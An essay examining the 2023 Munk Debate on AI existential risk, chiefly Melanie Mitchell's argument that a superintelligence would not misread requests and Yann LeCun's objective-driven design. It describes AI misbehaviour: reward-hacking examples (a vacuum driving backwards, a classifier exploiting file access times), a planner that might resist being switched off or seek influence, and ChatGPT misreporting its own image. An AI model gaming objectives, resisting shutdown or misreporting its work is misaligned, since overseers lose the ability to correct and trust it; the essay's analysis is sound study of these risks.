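# The Misunderstanding Objection at the 2023 Munk Debate on AI Existential Risk

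## What was the 2023 Munk Debate on AI about?

The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence took place in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Four prominent AI researchers debated the motion "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark supported it, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell opposed it. Part of Mitchell's case was the misunderstanding objection, which holds that a machine much smarter than people would surely understand what they meant by a request, and so would not cause a disaster by misinterpreting it. Newcomers to the subject can easily think of this objection on their own. The dispute over it is about what intelligence guarantees.

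The Munk Debates are a Canadian series that usually holds two public debates a year. Peter Munk, who founded the mining company Barrick Gold, started the series in 2008 with Rudyard Griffiths, a broadcaster and publisher who chairs it and moderated the AI debate. According to Munk Debates' *Championing civil and substantive public debate*, the money comes from the Munk family, through a charity called the Aurea Foundation, and from more than 4,700 individual donors. Most of the motions are political. The previous debate, in November 2022, was about whether to trust the mainstream media, and earlier ones dealt with foreign aid, taxes on the rich and relations with Russia. Anyone can buy a ticket, so the debaters were addressing a general audience interested in public affairs, few of whom would have had a technical background.

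The debate sold out Roy Thomson Hall, a large concert hall, according to the organisers in Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. It was also shown on television. CPAC's *Munk Debates*, the programme page of a Canadian public affairs channel, lists it as an episode but gives no air date, so the listing does not show whether it was broadcast live. Complexity Digest's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* directed readers to the recording on YouTube. A podcast version of an hour and 33 minutes came out a week after the debate, on 29 June, as Munk Debates' *Be it Resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat* (2023). Griffiths had also interviewed each debater separately before the event, and he published the interviews through The Hub, the online news outlet he runs (Griffiths, 2023).

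### The debaters

Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. He and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple computing units on large amounts of data. Nearly all the AI systems in the news in 2023 used deep learning. LeCun was then a professor at New York University and chief AI scientist at Meta, which owns Facebook. Two of the three people most closely associated with the technology therefore argued opposite sides of whether it could end in catastrophe.

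Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became known as a cosmologist and later moved into machine learning. He is also president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Mitchell studies how people and machines form abstract concepts and draw analogies at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. Her 2019 book for general readers, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, discusses at length what AI systems fail to understand. This background matters for her argument at the debate because she has spent much of her career looking for common-sense understanding in machines and not finding it.

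She had also argued the point in 2021 on the Munk Debates podcast, where she opposed the motion that the quest for "true AI" was one of the great existential risks of the time. Her opponent was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, an essay on that exchange, reports her saying that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people meant by incomplete instructions, and that one that could not should not be called truly intelligent.

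### Why the subject was in the news

Two years after that podcast, a question once discussed mainly by specialists was front-page news. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Both are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions, write essays and produce computer code. Their fluency surprised many researchers. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, reports that Bengio told the audience it had become hard to tell such systems from a person in conversation, though they still reasoned poorly.

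On 22 March 2023 Tegmark's institute published an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments". Its signatories, including Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The debate's organisers emphasised Tegmark's connection to the letter when they promoted the event. In their listing, Munk Debates' *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they introduced him as having led the letter with Musk, and described it as a call by more than 1,000 scientists for a moratorium on models like ChatGPT. This description was imprecise, because the request covered the training of more powerful systems and not ChatGPT itself.

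The second document appeared on 30 May, about three weeks before the debate. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, issued a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, but LeCun did not. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, also signed.

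After months of warnings about AI, the Munk Debates also featured sceptics. In June, the month of the debate, the series' podcast hosted the security technologist Bruce Schneier. In *Munk Dialogue with Bruce Schneier*, Schneier (2023) argued that people were overstating the dangers of AI and that chatbots might even strengthen democracy.

The organisers' description of the evening, in Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), combined several worries: deepfakes and mass propaganda, the concentration of economic and political power in a few corporations, and the loss of control over powerful AI systems whose goals run against human survival. Only the last of these is plainly about an existential threat. This mixture reflected how people were talking about AI that summer, and the debaters likewise often moved between present harms and the end of humanity.

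### What the terms mean

Griffiths, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defined an existential threat as something that could end humanity or permanently destroy its potential. This would include a future in which people survive but permanently lose any say over what happens to them, though it might not include a disaster that killed a great many people if civilisation recovered. This distinction came up when the debaters discussed a catastrophe that killed one percent of humanity. According to Video Highlight, Griffiths gave the definition only after the rebuttals, so audience members had already voted once on the motion using their own understanding of the term.

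The motion contains no time limit and singles out no particular line of AI research, as Byrnes (2023) pointed out in *munk ai debate confusions and possible cruxes*. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who sides with Bengio and Tegmark, argued that if astronomers found a giant meteor on course to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an "existential threat" because 2123 is far off. On that reading, doubts about whether chatbots would soon lead to anything dangerous do not defeat the motion. The motion also does not cover policy. Byrnes considers the danger very large but was mildly opposed to the proposed ban on big training runs.

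A superintelligence is a machine that surpasses humans in all, or nearly all, intellectual tasks. Nobody had built one in June 2023. Tegmark said such a machine could, for example, be better than people at persuading and manipulating them, starting companies, building robots and doing scientific research. Mitchell complained in her rebuttal that people use the word without a clear idea of what it means or how hard one would be to build.

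Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. It can fail if the system has a misspecified goal, meaning that the goal it was given or trained to pursue differs from what its makers wanted. Suppose a company wants its video site to please viewers, and trains the software to maximise the minutes they spend watching, because minutes are easy to count. The software may then learn to serve whatever keeps people from leaving, including material they later regret watching. It does well at the goal it was given, but the company made a mistake in using minutes as a stand-in for satisfaction.

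An older illustration is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that this included his food. Russell used the story in his podcast debate with Mitchell, according to the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, an American computing research body. The fault could lie with whoever granted the wish, for taking it so literally when any sensible listener would have known that Midas wanted to go on eating, or with Midas, for wishing for the wrong thing.

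### The objection in brief

Mitchell's argument belongs with the first diagnosis. On this view, a system that surpasses people in every intellectual respect would also be better than people at working out what a person means by a request, including what the person left unsaid. It would therefore not cause a catastrophe by misreading an instruction, and a machine that did misread one so badly would not be superintelligent. Someone who asks a housekeeper to get rid of the mice in the kitchen does not need to add that the house should not be destroyed. Any competent housekeeper knows that, and a superintelligent machine would know it at least as well.

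In his opening statement, Tegmark described three ways superhuman AI could go wrong: people might give it goals that do not fully match their own, somebody might deliberately use it to do harm, or machines might outcompete people at work, in war and in government until humans had handed over control. The misunderstanding objection mainly addresses the first, because it relies on a machine's skill at interpreting requests. That skill offers no protection against a user who clearly asks for destruction, a danger Mitchell answered with separate arguments. LeCun based his confidence on how engineers would design the machines.

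### The running order and the rule for winning

At the start of the evening, audience members used their phones to vote for or against the motion and to say whether they might change their minds. Tegmark, LeCun, Bengio and Mitchell then gave opening statements in that order, alternating between the two sides. Mitchell set out the misunderstanding objection in hers. After each debater gave a short rebuttal, Griffiths led an open discussion among the four. The debaters made closing statements, and Griffiths invited the audience to vote again.

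The voting application failed at that point. Griffiths tried a show of hands, then told the audience that the organisers would email ticket holders a ballot within 24 hours and post the result on their website. He declared a draw for the time being.

The Munk Debates decide the winner by the swing, so the side that gains votes between the start and the end of a debate wins, even if most of the audience still votes against it. If support for a motion falls from 80% to 75%, for example, the opponents win with a quarter of the vote. In the AI debate, Munk Debates recorded a three-point swing to LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, but Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, noted that a clear majority had still backed it.

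## What did Melanie Mitchell argue about a superintelligence misreading a request?

Mitchell had been making this argument for almost four years before the Toronto debate. Her speech there was short and covered several other points, so most of her reasoning for the argument is in her earlier essays and interviews.

### Russell's climate machine

Mitchell's example in Toronto, of a machine that sets out to fix climate change and kills everyone, came from Stuart Russell, her opponent on the Munk podcast. Russell asked readers to imagine a superintelligent climate control system that is given the job of returning carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level. It concludes that the answer is to reduce the human population to zero, which would work because people cause the emissions. In *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, a New York Times essay, Mitchell (2019) argued that this machine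 combines qualities that do not belong together.

Mitchell started from Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including "general wisdom and social skills". A machine that dealt with pollution by killing the people who wanted it reduced would have neither. She objected that writers on the subject define a superintelligence as having superhuman social skills, but then give examples in which it lacks common sense.

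Mitchell wrote that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system, in which reasoning can't easily be separated from emotions, desires and the sense of self. She expected the same of a generally intelligent machine, so engineers would not be able to insert a goal into it. Its goals would develop as it lived among people, and the common sense and values it acquired in the process would temper how it pursued them.

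Mitchell borrowed a question from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter to show how strange a thinking machine might be. In 1979 he asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered "perhaps not". A person's neurons do a huge amount of calculation, but nobody can direct them to total a grocery bill, and a thinking machine might have no better access to its own circuits. The example proves little, since such a machine could use a calculator, as people do. Mitchell admitted that her wider claim, that general intelligence cannot exist without these apparently irrational human traits, was a conjecture. "I can’t prove it," she wrote.

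The machine in Russell's example is given a number to reach, and it does. He meant the story to show people giving a machine the wrong objective, and a machine that pursues that objective has not misread anything. Mitchell's essay opens with the science-fiction theme of machines that misinterpret what people want, and treats Russell's story as a recent example. She was already reading a badly chosen objective as a badly understood request, and much of the later dispute comes from this difference between their readings.

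### The 2021 debate with Russell

Mitchell and Stuart Russell debated each other on the Munk Debates podcast in an episode called "The Rise of Thinking Machines". Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), a notice from Russell's research centre, announced it on 9 February. The organisers' page, Munk Debates' *The Rise of Thinking Machines Debate*, presented the disagreement mainly as one about how far off superintelligence was, with one side warning that it was not far off and the other replying that AI was nowhere near human understanding. In remarks that the Computing Community Consortium quoted, Mitchell did say that superintelligence was not a short-term existential risk "since we are far from reaching that stage".

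In *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, AI safety researcher Alex Flint recounts that Mitchell imagined people giving a general-purpose AI a simple task and the machine using up all the energy in the universe to carry it out. She said such a machine would lack the common sense that ordinary people have, so it would be a mistake to call its intelligence superhuman.

Russell gave two replies. The first was the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable system might pursue goals that are good or terrible for people. The second was that a good goal is hard to write down. Engineers often give a machine an objective function, a formula that scores outcomes so that the machine can seek the highest score, and Russell doubted that anyone could fit everything people mean by "good" into one. His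 everyday example, according to the Computing Community Consortium, was software that maximises clicks on a web page. A single fixed objective like that gives no weight to anything else. Russell was worried about which goal a superintelligence would have, and both replies are consistent with it knowing what people wanted.

Flint thought the debaters were using "intelligent" in different senses. Russell meant able to steer the future flexibly towards a wide variety of goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to friendly or helpful. Flint considered both uses ordinary English. People may hesitate to call a corporation intelligent if it pursues a narrow, rigid aim, however effectively, and they may call a dog or horse intelligent because of how it responds to them, though it has little influence on the future. Flint wrote that the debate would have been better if the two had dropped the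 word and asked whether machines with Russell's kind of intelligence but without Mitchell's would be dangerous.

This diagnosis is useful, but it makes Mitchell's position seem more about wording than it was. If she had objected only to a word, she would have had no objection left once Russell called his machine "powerful" instead. In her 2019 essay, she argued that no mind gains general capability without social judgement, which could be true or false whatever people call the result. Flint's question depends on the two kinds of intelligence being separable, and Mitchell's main point was that they probably are not.

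### A good counter-argument

In April 2021 Mitchell discussed the argument at length with the podcast host Jeremie Harris, who was himself worried about existential risk. Harris (2021) published a transcript in *Existential risk from AI*. Mitchell said of the climate example, "to me, that seems crazy", because the supposedly superintelligent machine would have no sense that people value human life. She also rejected the orthogonality thesis, saying, "I just don’t believe that at all."

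Harris then offered a stronger version of Russell's story, in which the machine's mistake is much less obvious than killing everyone to cut emissions. The world is complicated, and a system that is very good at solving problems will find solutions no person would have thought of. If it optimises a single measure, he suggested, most of the available solutions may be catastrophic for reasons too subtle for anybody to foresee.

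Mitchell replied that she had not found that subtlety in Russell, but she called it "a good counter-argument to what I’m saying" and gave Bitcoin as an example. Its creators wanted a decentralised currency that would increase freedom and privacy. She said they were brilliant and that she did not know whether they had foreseen the environmental damage from the computing that keeps the currency running. A machine could likewise produce a solution with harmful side effects.

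Her Bitcoin example weakens her argument more than she acknowledged. Bitcoin's creators had grown up among other people and presumably had as much common sense as anyone. If they could cause serious harm by accident, so could a machine with excellent common sense. Mitchell answered that machines already cause such accidents without being intelligent, and mentioned the stock market "flash crash", in which automated trading played a part. She said she objected only to the idea of a superintelligence that people release with the power to destroy everything.

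In the interview, Mitchell also gave her fullest account of where a machine's common sense would come from. She said people probably evolved large brains to cope with one another, by modelling what others want and predicting what they will do. The jobs people want machines to do, such as driving and cleaning houses, require the same skill. She would bet that no machine could reach human-level intelligence without something like growing up in a human culture, where it would also absorb values. She therefore found it odd to imagine a passive, programmable superintelligence. Children learn values by acting on their own, and a machine that learned the same way would also have autonomy.

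Harris pointed out that Adolf Hitler had parents, and asked about a superintelligence that somebody raised badly. "It's possible," Mitchell said. "I just see it as a very distant kind of risk." Her deeper theory therefore gives less reassurance than the slogan about misread requests, because it makes the safety of a superintelligent machine depend on an upbringing that could fail.

### Doing what people mean

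Mitchell returned to the subject in December 2022 in a Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* She began with an old computer on which she had learned to program. When a command produced an error, she could type "DWIM", short for "Do What I Mean", and the machine would guess what she had intended. The guess was right surprisingly often. She suggested that alignment is a larger version of the same problem.

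She knew that current machines handled it badly. One researcher, suspicious of an image classifier's excellent results, found that it was sorting pictures by how long each file took to open, which worked because the different classes were stored in databases with slightly different access times. Another programmer wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop hitting the furniture, so he rewarded speed and penalised collisions on the front bumper, and the vacuum cleaner learned to drive backwards.

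Mitchell accepted that machines often fail to do what people mean, and she attributed this to a lack of understanding. If she is right, we might expect such failures to become less common as machines come to grasp human concepts. Many alignment researchers expect some of them to persist. The vacuum cleaner's behavior is consistent with both views. Mitchell would point out that it knew nothing about furniture, but its programmer had also rewarded the wrong thing, and a much cleverer robot that learned from the same rewards might have found the same trick.

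Mitchell did not think machines would easily gain the necessary understanding. Some researchers hoped machines could infer human values by watching people, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. She doubted that this would work for ideas like kindness or truthfulness. People want an AI assistant to tell the truth, for example, but also to protect privacy and avoid needless insults, and nobody can list all the exceptions. She thought machines would first have to grasp concepts as people do, which she considered the most important open problem in AI.

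Mitchell also gives her clearest statement of what she was rejecting in the column. Russell defines an intelligent entity, roughly, as one that chooses actions it can expect to achieve its objectives, given what it has perceived. Bostrom adds the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, which says that an intelligent agent will tend to protect itself, improve itself and acquire resources whatever its final goal, because these help with almost any goal. Together, these ideas imply that a superintelligence with the goal of making paper clips would turn the world's resources into paper clips. Mitchell granted that Russell's conclusion follows from these premises, but she objected to the underlying view of intelligence, in which a mind is a device for achieving goals that come from outside it.

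Mitchell wrote that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of such an intelligence. In people, at least, intelligence is closely tied to goals, values and culture. That is a fair description of people, but they are only one kind of mind, and we can learn little about what else is possible by studying only them. Mitchell partly recognised this when she concluded that researchers could not even define the alignment problem without a better theory of intelligence. If that is so, they also cannot say that the problem will take care of itself.

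### The opening statement in Toronto

According to Video Highlight, Mitchell began by saying that AI posed no existential threat in the near future and that the fear of extinction rested on speculation without scientific evidence. She then went through three ways AI might supposedly end humanity.

In the first scenario, a superintelligent machine turns malevolent. Mitchell called this unrealistic for the foreseeable future because, as she had told Griffiths in an interview published by The Hub (2023), AI systems have no agency or desires: "They don’t want anything." People project intentions onto a chatbot because it uses human language, and she thought they found it very hard to stop.

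In the second scenario, people ask a well-meaning machine to fix climate change, and it wipes them out because it misunderstands the request. According to Video Highlight, Mitchell said it was a fallacy to think that a machine could be smarter than people in all respects and still lack a common-sense understanding of what they are asking for and why. People want climate change fixed partly to avoid extinction. She added that intelligence includes insight into one's own goals and the likely effects of one's actions.

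Mitchell called the error the fallacy of "dumb superintelligence", a phrase the AI researcher Richard Loosemore had used in the title of a 2012 essay.

Since 2019, Russell's carbon dioxide target had become a request in plain language, which a listener can misunderstand, so the example now suited Mitchell's argument much better than the original did. She had also become more confident. She had once said she could not prove her claim, but now she called the opposing view a fallacy. A debate leaves little room for "maybe I'm wrong", a phrase she had used with Harris, but her published work does not contain the evidence to justify the word "fallacy".

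The third route was a genocidal group using AI as a weapon. Mitchell answered that terrorists could attempt an attack with or without AI, that information about making weapons was already online, and that the complexity of modern society would hinder any plan to kill everyone. She had told Griffiths that this scenario was "the only plausible one" on the other side, which implies that she did not find the misreading scenario plausible.

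### The argument step by step

Mitchell never set her reasoning out formally. For the climate example it comes to something like this:

1. A superintelligence surpasses people in all, or nearly all, intellectual tasks.
2. Working out what a person means by a request, including what the person leaves unsaid, is an intellectual task, and people manage it with ordinary common sense.
3. A superintelligence would therefore understand a request at least as well as a competent person.
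4. Any competent person knows that someone who asks for a solution to climate change wants humanity to survive it.
5. A system that understands what a request means will act on it as the person meant it.
6. So a superintelligence that received this request would not respond by wiping out humanity.

The argument's first step is a definition of superintelligence. Because the definition says "nearly all", a machine could qualify by beating people at science, engineering and strategy, even if it were poor at reading their wishes. Bostrom's version, which Mitchell quoted, suited her argument better because it explicitly includes social skills. Tegmark also helped her by counting manipulation among a superhuman machine's skills, since it is hard to see how a machine could manipulate people without a good idea of what they want.

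The fourth step is true of the extreme case but less secure for others. People obviously would rather not die, but they disagree about how much economic hardship they would accept for a stable climate. For a request like that, there may be no single intention for a machine to find, however perceptive it is. Mitchell had made a similar point in Quanta Magazine, where she noted that people often act against their own values and that it is unclear whose values a machine should learn.

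Mitchell left the fifth step unstated, but a reader who commented on *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* noticed it in the 2021 exchange. The reader wrote that a capable AI might well be able to tell what people say from what they mean, but that Mitchell seemed to also assume it would look back at its own training and correct any similar mistake there, which it might not do. A grown woman can understand perfectly what her parents wanted her to want, discover that she wants something different, and pursue that instead.

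In her 2019 essay, Mitchell argued that an intelligent machine's values develop together with its understanding, so a machine that knew what people cared about would probably have come to care about some of it too. This would supply a motive for step five. But a machine with its own values and the autonomy of a grown child may refuse other requests for the same reason it may refuse to slaughter humanity, which is that it finds the idea repugnant. Her theory predicts a machine with roughly decent values, but on stage the misunderstanding objection sounded like a promise that the machine would do as people ask.

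### A machine without common sense

Mitchell's second answer concerned a machine that could outthink people at many things but still misread their requests. She argued that such a machine would not be superintelligent, because it would lack a basic part of intelligence. According to Video Highlight, she said it would make no sense to give it unchecked autonomy and resources.

This answer covers a case that the numbered argument leaves out. If superintelligence includes good sense by definition, the argument doesn't apply to machines without good sense, which are the ones most likely to cause an accident. Something else has to keep those machines from doing harm, and in this part of her speech Mitchell relied on human prudence.

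Her own earlier remarks give reason to doubt that prudence is enough, since they suggest that people do hand control to systems that lack common sense. She told Harris in 2021 that the greater threat came from giving autonomy to machines that "are not intelligent at all". She thought people trusted AI too much, and cited a report from a committee that included Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as a sign that influential people believed reliable autonomous weapons were almost ready. She also said society had already failed to adapt to the spread of disinformation on social media.

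Mitchell could answer that harms of this sort are serious but not existential. A trading program can cause a crash without being able to take over the world, and a machine that can't understand a simple request might not be smart enough to outwit humanity. That position is reasonable, but it assumes that machines cannot become dangerously good at planning, persuasion or research while staying bad at understanding what people want, which is what she originally conjectured.

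### Distance and distraction

Mitchell spent less time on the misunderstanding objection than on arguing that nobody was close to building a superintelligence and that worrying about one was already doing harm.

In her rebuttal, Mitchell described human intelligence as a specialised biological machine that fits human problems, needs and social life. She said that AI systems learn from data people have made but don't acquire the basic understanding of the world behind it. She reminded the audience that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s had wrongly made similar predictions about superintelligent machines. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) gives examples. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected a primitive neural network to lead to a computer that could walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. Two years later the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that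 within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

The same paper explains why Mitchell gives common sense so much weight. In the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs built from rules that human specialists had written down. The programs broke down in unfamiliar situations because the specialists relied on background knowledge they didn't realize they had, and so never wrote it down. Deep learning later replaced most of the handwritten rules, but its systems still made errors no person would make, often because they had learned a shortcut to the right answer instead of the concept. To Mitchell, this looked like the same lack of common sense that had limited expert systems.

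The economist Joshua Gans, who attended the debate and sided with LeCun and Mitchell, summarised Mitchell's case in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*. She argued, in his summary, that superintelligent machines will not arrive soon, because being part of a biological and social world matters to intelligence, and that if they do arrive, "their very intelligence will stop them from destroying the planet". He thought all four debaters were too superficial to be convincing.

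The two lines of defence in his summary both rest on the idea that real intelligence needs the common sense that comes from living in the world with other people, so the second is not the independent fallback it appears to be. If that idea is right, superintelligence is far off, because nobody knows how to give a machine such a life, and it will be fairly safe when it comes. If it is wrong, and engineers can reach very high capability by some other path, both defences could fail together, because the machines may come early and may also lack the good sense that was supposed to restrain them.

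Mitchell did not claim to be certain about the distance. She had told Harris that she certainly did not think existential risk from AI was impossible, and had named a result that would shift her opinion. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor have a bet on whether a machine will pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, in which expert judges question it for hours. She said she would be very surprised if one passed, but that it would make her more willing to believe the system had some general intelligence.

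Mitchell's remaining argument was that fear of extinction could itself do harm. In her opening she compared talk of extinction to unfounded speculation about vaccines, which can lead to calls for halting something beneficial, and warned that restricting AI could hold back science, health care and education. She also wanted the audience to take disinformation and job losses seriously as present harms, and thought claims about extinction diverted attention from them. She had told Griffiths in the interview for The Hub that companies had their own reasons to encourage such claims, since "it’s also great marketing" to say that a product could destroy humanity.

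The complaint about distraction has no bearing on whether the motion was true, because a real danger can still take attention away from other dangers. The forecast is only loosely relevant, since the motion set no time limit. The misunderstanding objection was therefore more important to Mitchell's case than its few sentences on stage would suggest. It was her only reason for thinking that a superintelligence, once built, would not cause a disaster by mistake.

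She may have returned to it during the open discussion. After an exchange about whether humanity was sailing towards a waterfall, a speaker discussed machines that are far smarter than people in every way but may still misinterpret their goals. Video Highlight does not identify the speaker and presents this as a real possibility, which is the opposite of Mitchell's view. However, the same passage also mentions failed predictions, which Mitchell had raised in her rebuttal, and the existential risk from genetic engineering, which she had raised in her interview with Harris.

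After the debate, Mitchell kept giving examples of machines that fail to do what people ask. At a public lecture at Princeton with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, she described telling ChatGPT to draw a room without an elephant in it. The picture contained an elephant, but ChatGPT's reply told the user that it did not. In the transcript, which the two published in *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, Narayanan explains that the chatbot passed the request to a separate image generator and had no access to the resulting image.

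## Why did Yann LeCun expect powerful machines to stay obedient?

LeCun accepted that engineers could build machines with superhuman intelligence, but unlike Mitchell, he did not argue that such machines would be safe because they understood people. In his interview for The Hub before the debate, he called large language models such as ChatGPT "intrinsically unsafe". He did not think scaling them up would produce human-level intelligence, but he said that anyone who did should expect the result to be unsafe too.

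LeCun's confidence came from a different design, objective-driven AI, in which a system plans its actions to satisfy built-in objectives and safety constraints. Nobody had built such a system. "So we don’t know if it works," he told Griffiths, though he also said he had a solution and was not worried.

### How objective-driven AI would work

Engineers cannot find a goal inside a language model to inspect or replace. Companies mostly shape its behavior by fine-tuning it, or training it further on examples of good answers. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) wrote that he wanted systems that were controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning."

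LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, had already described the architecture. Slides by LeCun (2023) from the month after the debate present the same set of modules under the name "Objective-Driven AI". When the system plans, it goes through these steps:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. An actor module, the planner, proposes a sequence of actions.
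3. A world model predicts the states that those actions would lead to.
4. A cost module scores each predicted state for "discomfort" and adds up the scores.
5. The actor revises the sequence to lower the total, going back through the earlier steps as often as necessary.
6. The system carries out the first action, or the first few, and then starts again from what it now perceives.
7. It stores the states and their costs in memory, so that it can learn from them later.

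Engineers have long controlled machinery in a similar way. According to the lecture notes *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), the main difference is that LeCun's system would learn its world model.

The cost of a state *s* has two parts, C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s). IC is the intrinsic cost, which engineers hard-wire and the machine cannot change by learning. TC comes from a trainable "critic" that predicts future intrinsic costs, so the machine can account for distant consequences without simulating all of them. Each part is a weighted sum of smaller terms. The intrinsic cost is IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …, where each term supplies one drive and each weight *u* sets its strength. The safety constraints are part of the intrinsic cost. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists the violation of "hard-coded behavioral constraints"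 as one source of intrinsic cost, along with damage to the machine.

Suppose a household robot has to fetch coffee and picks the route with the lowest penalty, which starts at one point per second. The direct route takes 10 seconds but would knock over a toddler, and a longer route takes 15. If a safety term adds 100 points for hitting a person, the direct route's penalty is 110 and the longer one's is 15, so the robot takes the longer route. The robot only needs to predict the collision and have a safety term that penalizes it; it doesn't need to be kind or work out what its owner would have wanted.

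Such a system could still fail. In the example, a safety term that covers only people would not protect the cat. The system could also fail if its weights were wrong. In LeCun's paper, a module called the configurator sets them to suit the task. If it cut the weight on the safety term to a hundredth, the direct route would total 11 points and the robot would take it. LeCun wrote that the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent a drift towards bad behavior, but his description of the cost module lets the weights vary and makes no exception for safety. He called the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal.

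Because planning is slow, LeCun also proposed training a faster module to imitate the system's plans, much as a practised driver stops thinking about each turn of the wheel. This module acts without using the world model or the cost. When it is in control, the machine's safety depends on how well it has learned to imitate those plans, including in new situations.

### The desire to dominate

LeCun's best-known argument is that intelligence does not bring a desire for power. He told Griffiths that people seek dominance because evolution made them a social species with a hierarchy, like baboons and chimpanzees, and that orangutans have no desire to dominate anybody. He added that the smartest people are generally not the ones who want to lead. On this view, engineers could build machines "subservient to us" simply by leaving out the drive for dominance that evolution gave people.

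This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine would want to rule the world merely because it was clever. But a machine could also seek control as a means to another goal, an idea called instrumental convergence, which Mitchell described in Quanta Magazine. Russell's version is that "you can’t fetch the coffee when you’re dead". The coffee robot has no drive to survive, but if its world model predicts that somebody is about to switch it off, a plan that prevents this may have a lower cost than one that allows it.

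LeCun could add a term that penalises resistance to being switched off. His argument would then depend on engineers anticipating the problem and writing the term correctly, rather than on the example of orangutans. In his 2022 paper, he also suggests giving a machine good feelings when it is "influencing the state of the world", to encourage it to act and learn. A planner that finds influence rewarding has some reason to seek more of it, even without a desire to dominate.

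### Turbojets

LeCun told Griffiths that AI safety was "just another engineering problem". He compared asking in 2023 how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make turbojets safe, before there was a design to work on. Engineers later made jet engines extremely reliable through decades of hard work, and he expected the same of AI. On stage, according to Video Highlight, he said developers would begin with a system about as smart as a mouse and check that it behaved properly before making it smarter.

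LeCun accepted that there would be accidents. In a comment reproduced in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, he wrote that getting AI safety slightly wrong might hurt some people, as cars and airplanes had, but "will not wipe out humanity".

That last claim needs its own argument, because the comparison with jets holds only if every failure will be small enough to learn from, which Tegmark disputed. After a plane crash, investigators can study the wreckage, and the rest of the fleet stays under human control. The comparison also holds only if good behavior at one level of ability reliably predicts behavior at the next. A mouse-level system can't invent a technology or work out that its designers are testing it, so testing it can't show what it would do if it could do either.

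LeCun's method still has considerable merit. *Munk Debate on AI*, a short commentary on the event, argues that he was not opposed to AI safety and that an empirical, step-by-step approach may be the most realistic available. It is hard to see how anyone could make a machine safe without building and testing weaker versions. But LeCun told the audience that the risk was negligible, and a sensible plan for reducing a risk does not show that it was already tiny.

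### Stopping in time

LeCun said that if engineers found they could not make such machines safe, "we’re just not going to build it". He argued that people do not want dangerous products, so only someone with bad intentions would have a reason to make them. His examples were nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for a nuclear-powered rocket. Both had seemed promising in the 1950s, but he said people gave them up because they were too dangerous.

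During the same years, however, governments built thousands of nuclear weapons. They knew the danger but went ahead because they feared what their rivals would do. A company or country that expects a decisive advantage from powerful AI is in a position more like those governments' than a nuclear car firm's.

LeCun's opinion of language models is also a problem for this argument. He considered them intrinsically unsafe, yet companies, including his employer, Meta, were racing to build and sell them. He could fairly reply that the models were too weak for their faults to threaten humanity. But then he was relying on people to stop later, when the machines would be more valuable and stopping would cost more.

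### Stronger AI for the good side

Griffiths asked LeCun about people who would use AI to do harm. LeCun answered that the good people were "considerably more numerous and well-funded" and would have more powerful AI. He pointed to social media, where companies already used AI to find and remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech.

Content moderation is an easy case for defenders because a platform can miss some propaganda without disaster, whereas missing a single engineered disease could be disastrous. On stage, LeCun conceded that the attacker sometimes has the advantage, but he saw no reason to think this would always be true of AI. Attackers would need an advantage in only one sufficiently destructive kind of attack to threaten humanity.

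LeCun's answer to misuse also requires the good side to have powerful AI that does what it is told, so it depends on his design for safe machines. If researchers learn to make machines powerful before they learn to control them, more money will not help, because the good side's own machines will be part of the danger.

### Byrnes's critique

A month before the debate, Steven Byrnes examined that design in detail in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He accepted much of LeCun's picture of how a brain-like AI might work, but argued that it could be safe only if somebody worked out what to put in the intrinsic cost module, a hard problem that LeCun had barely discussed.

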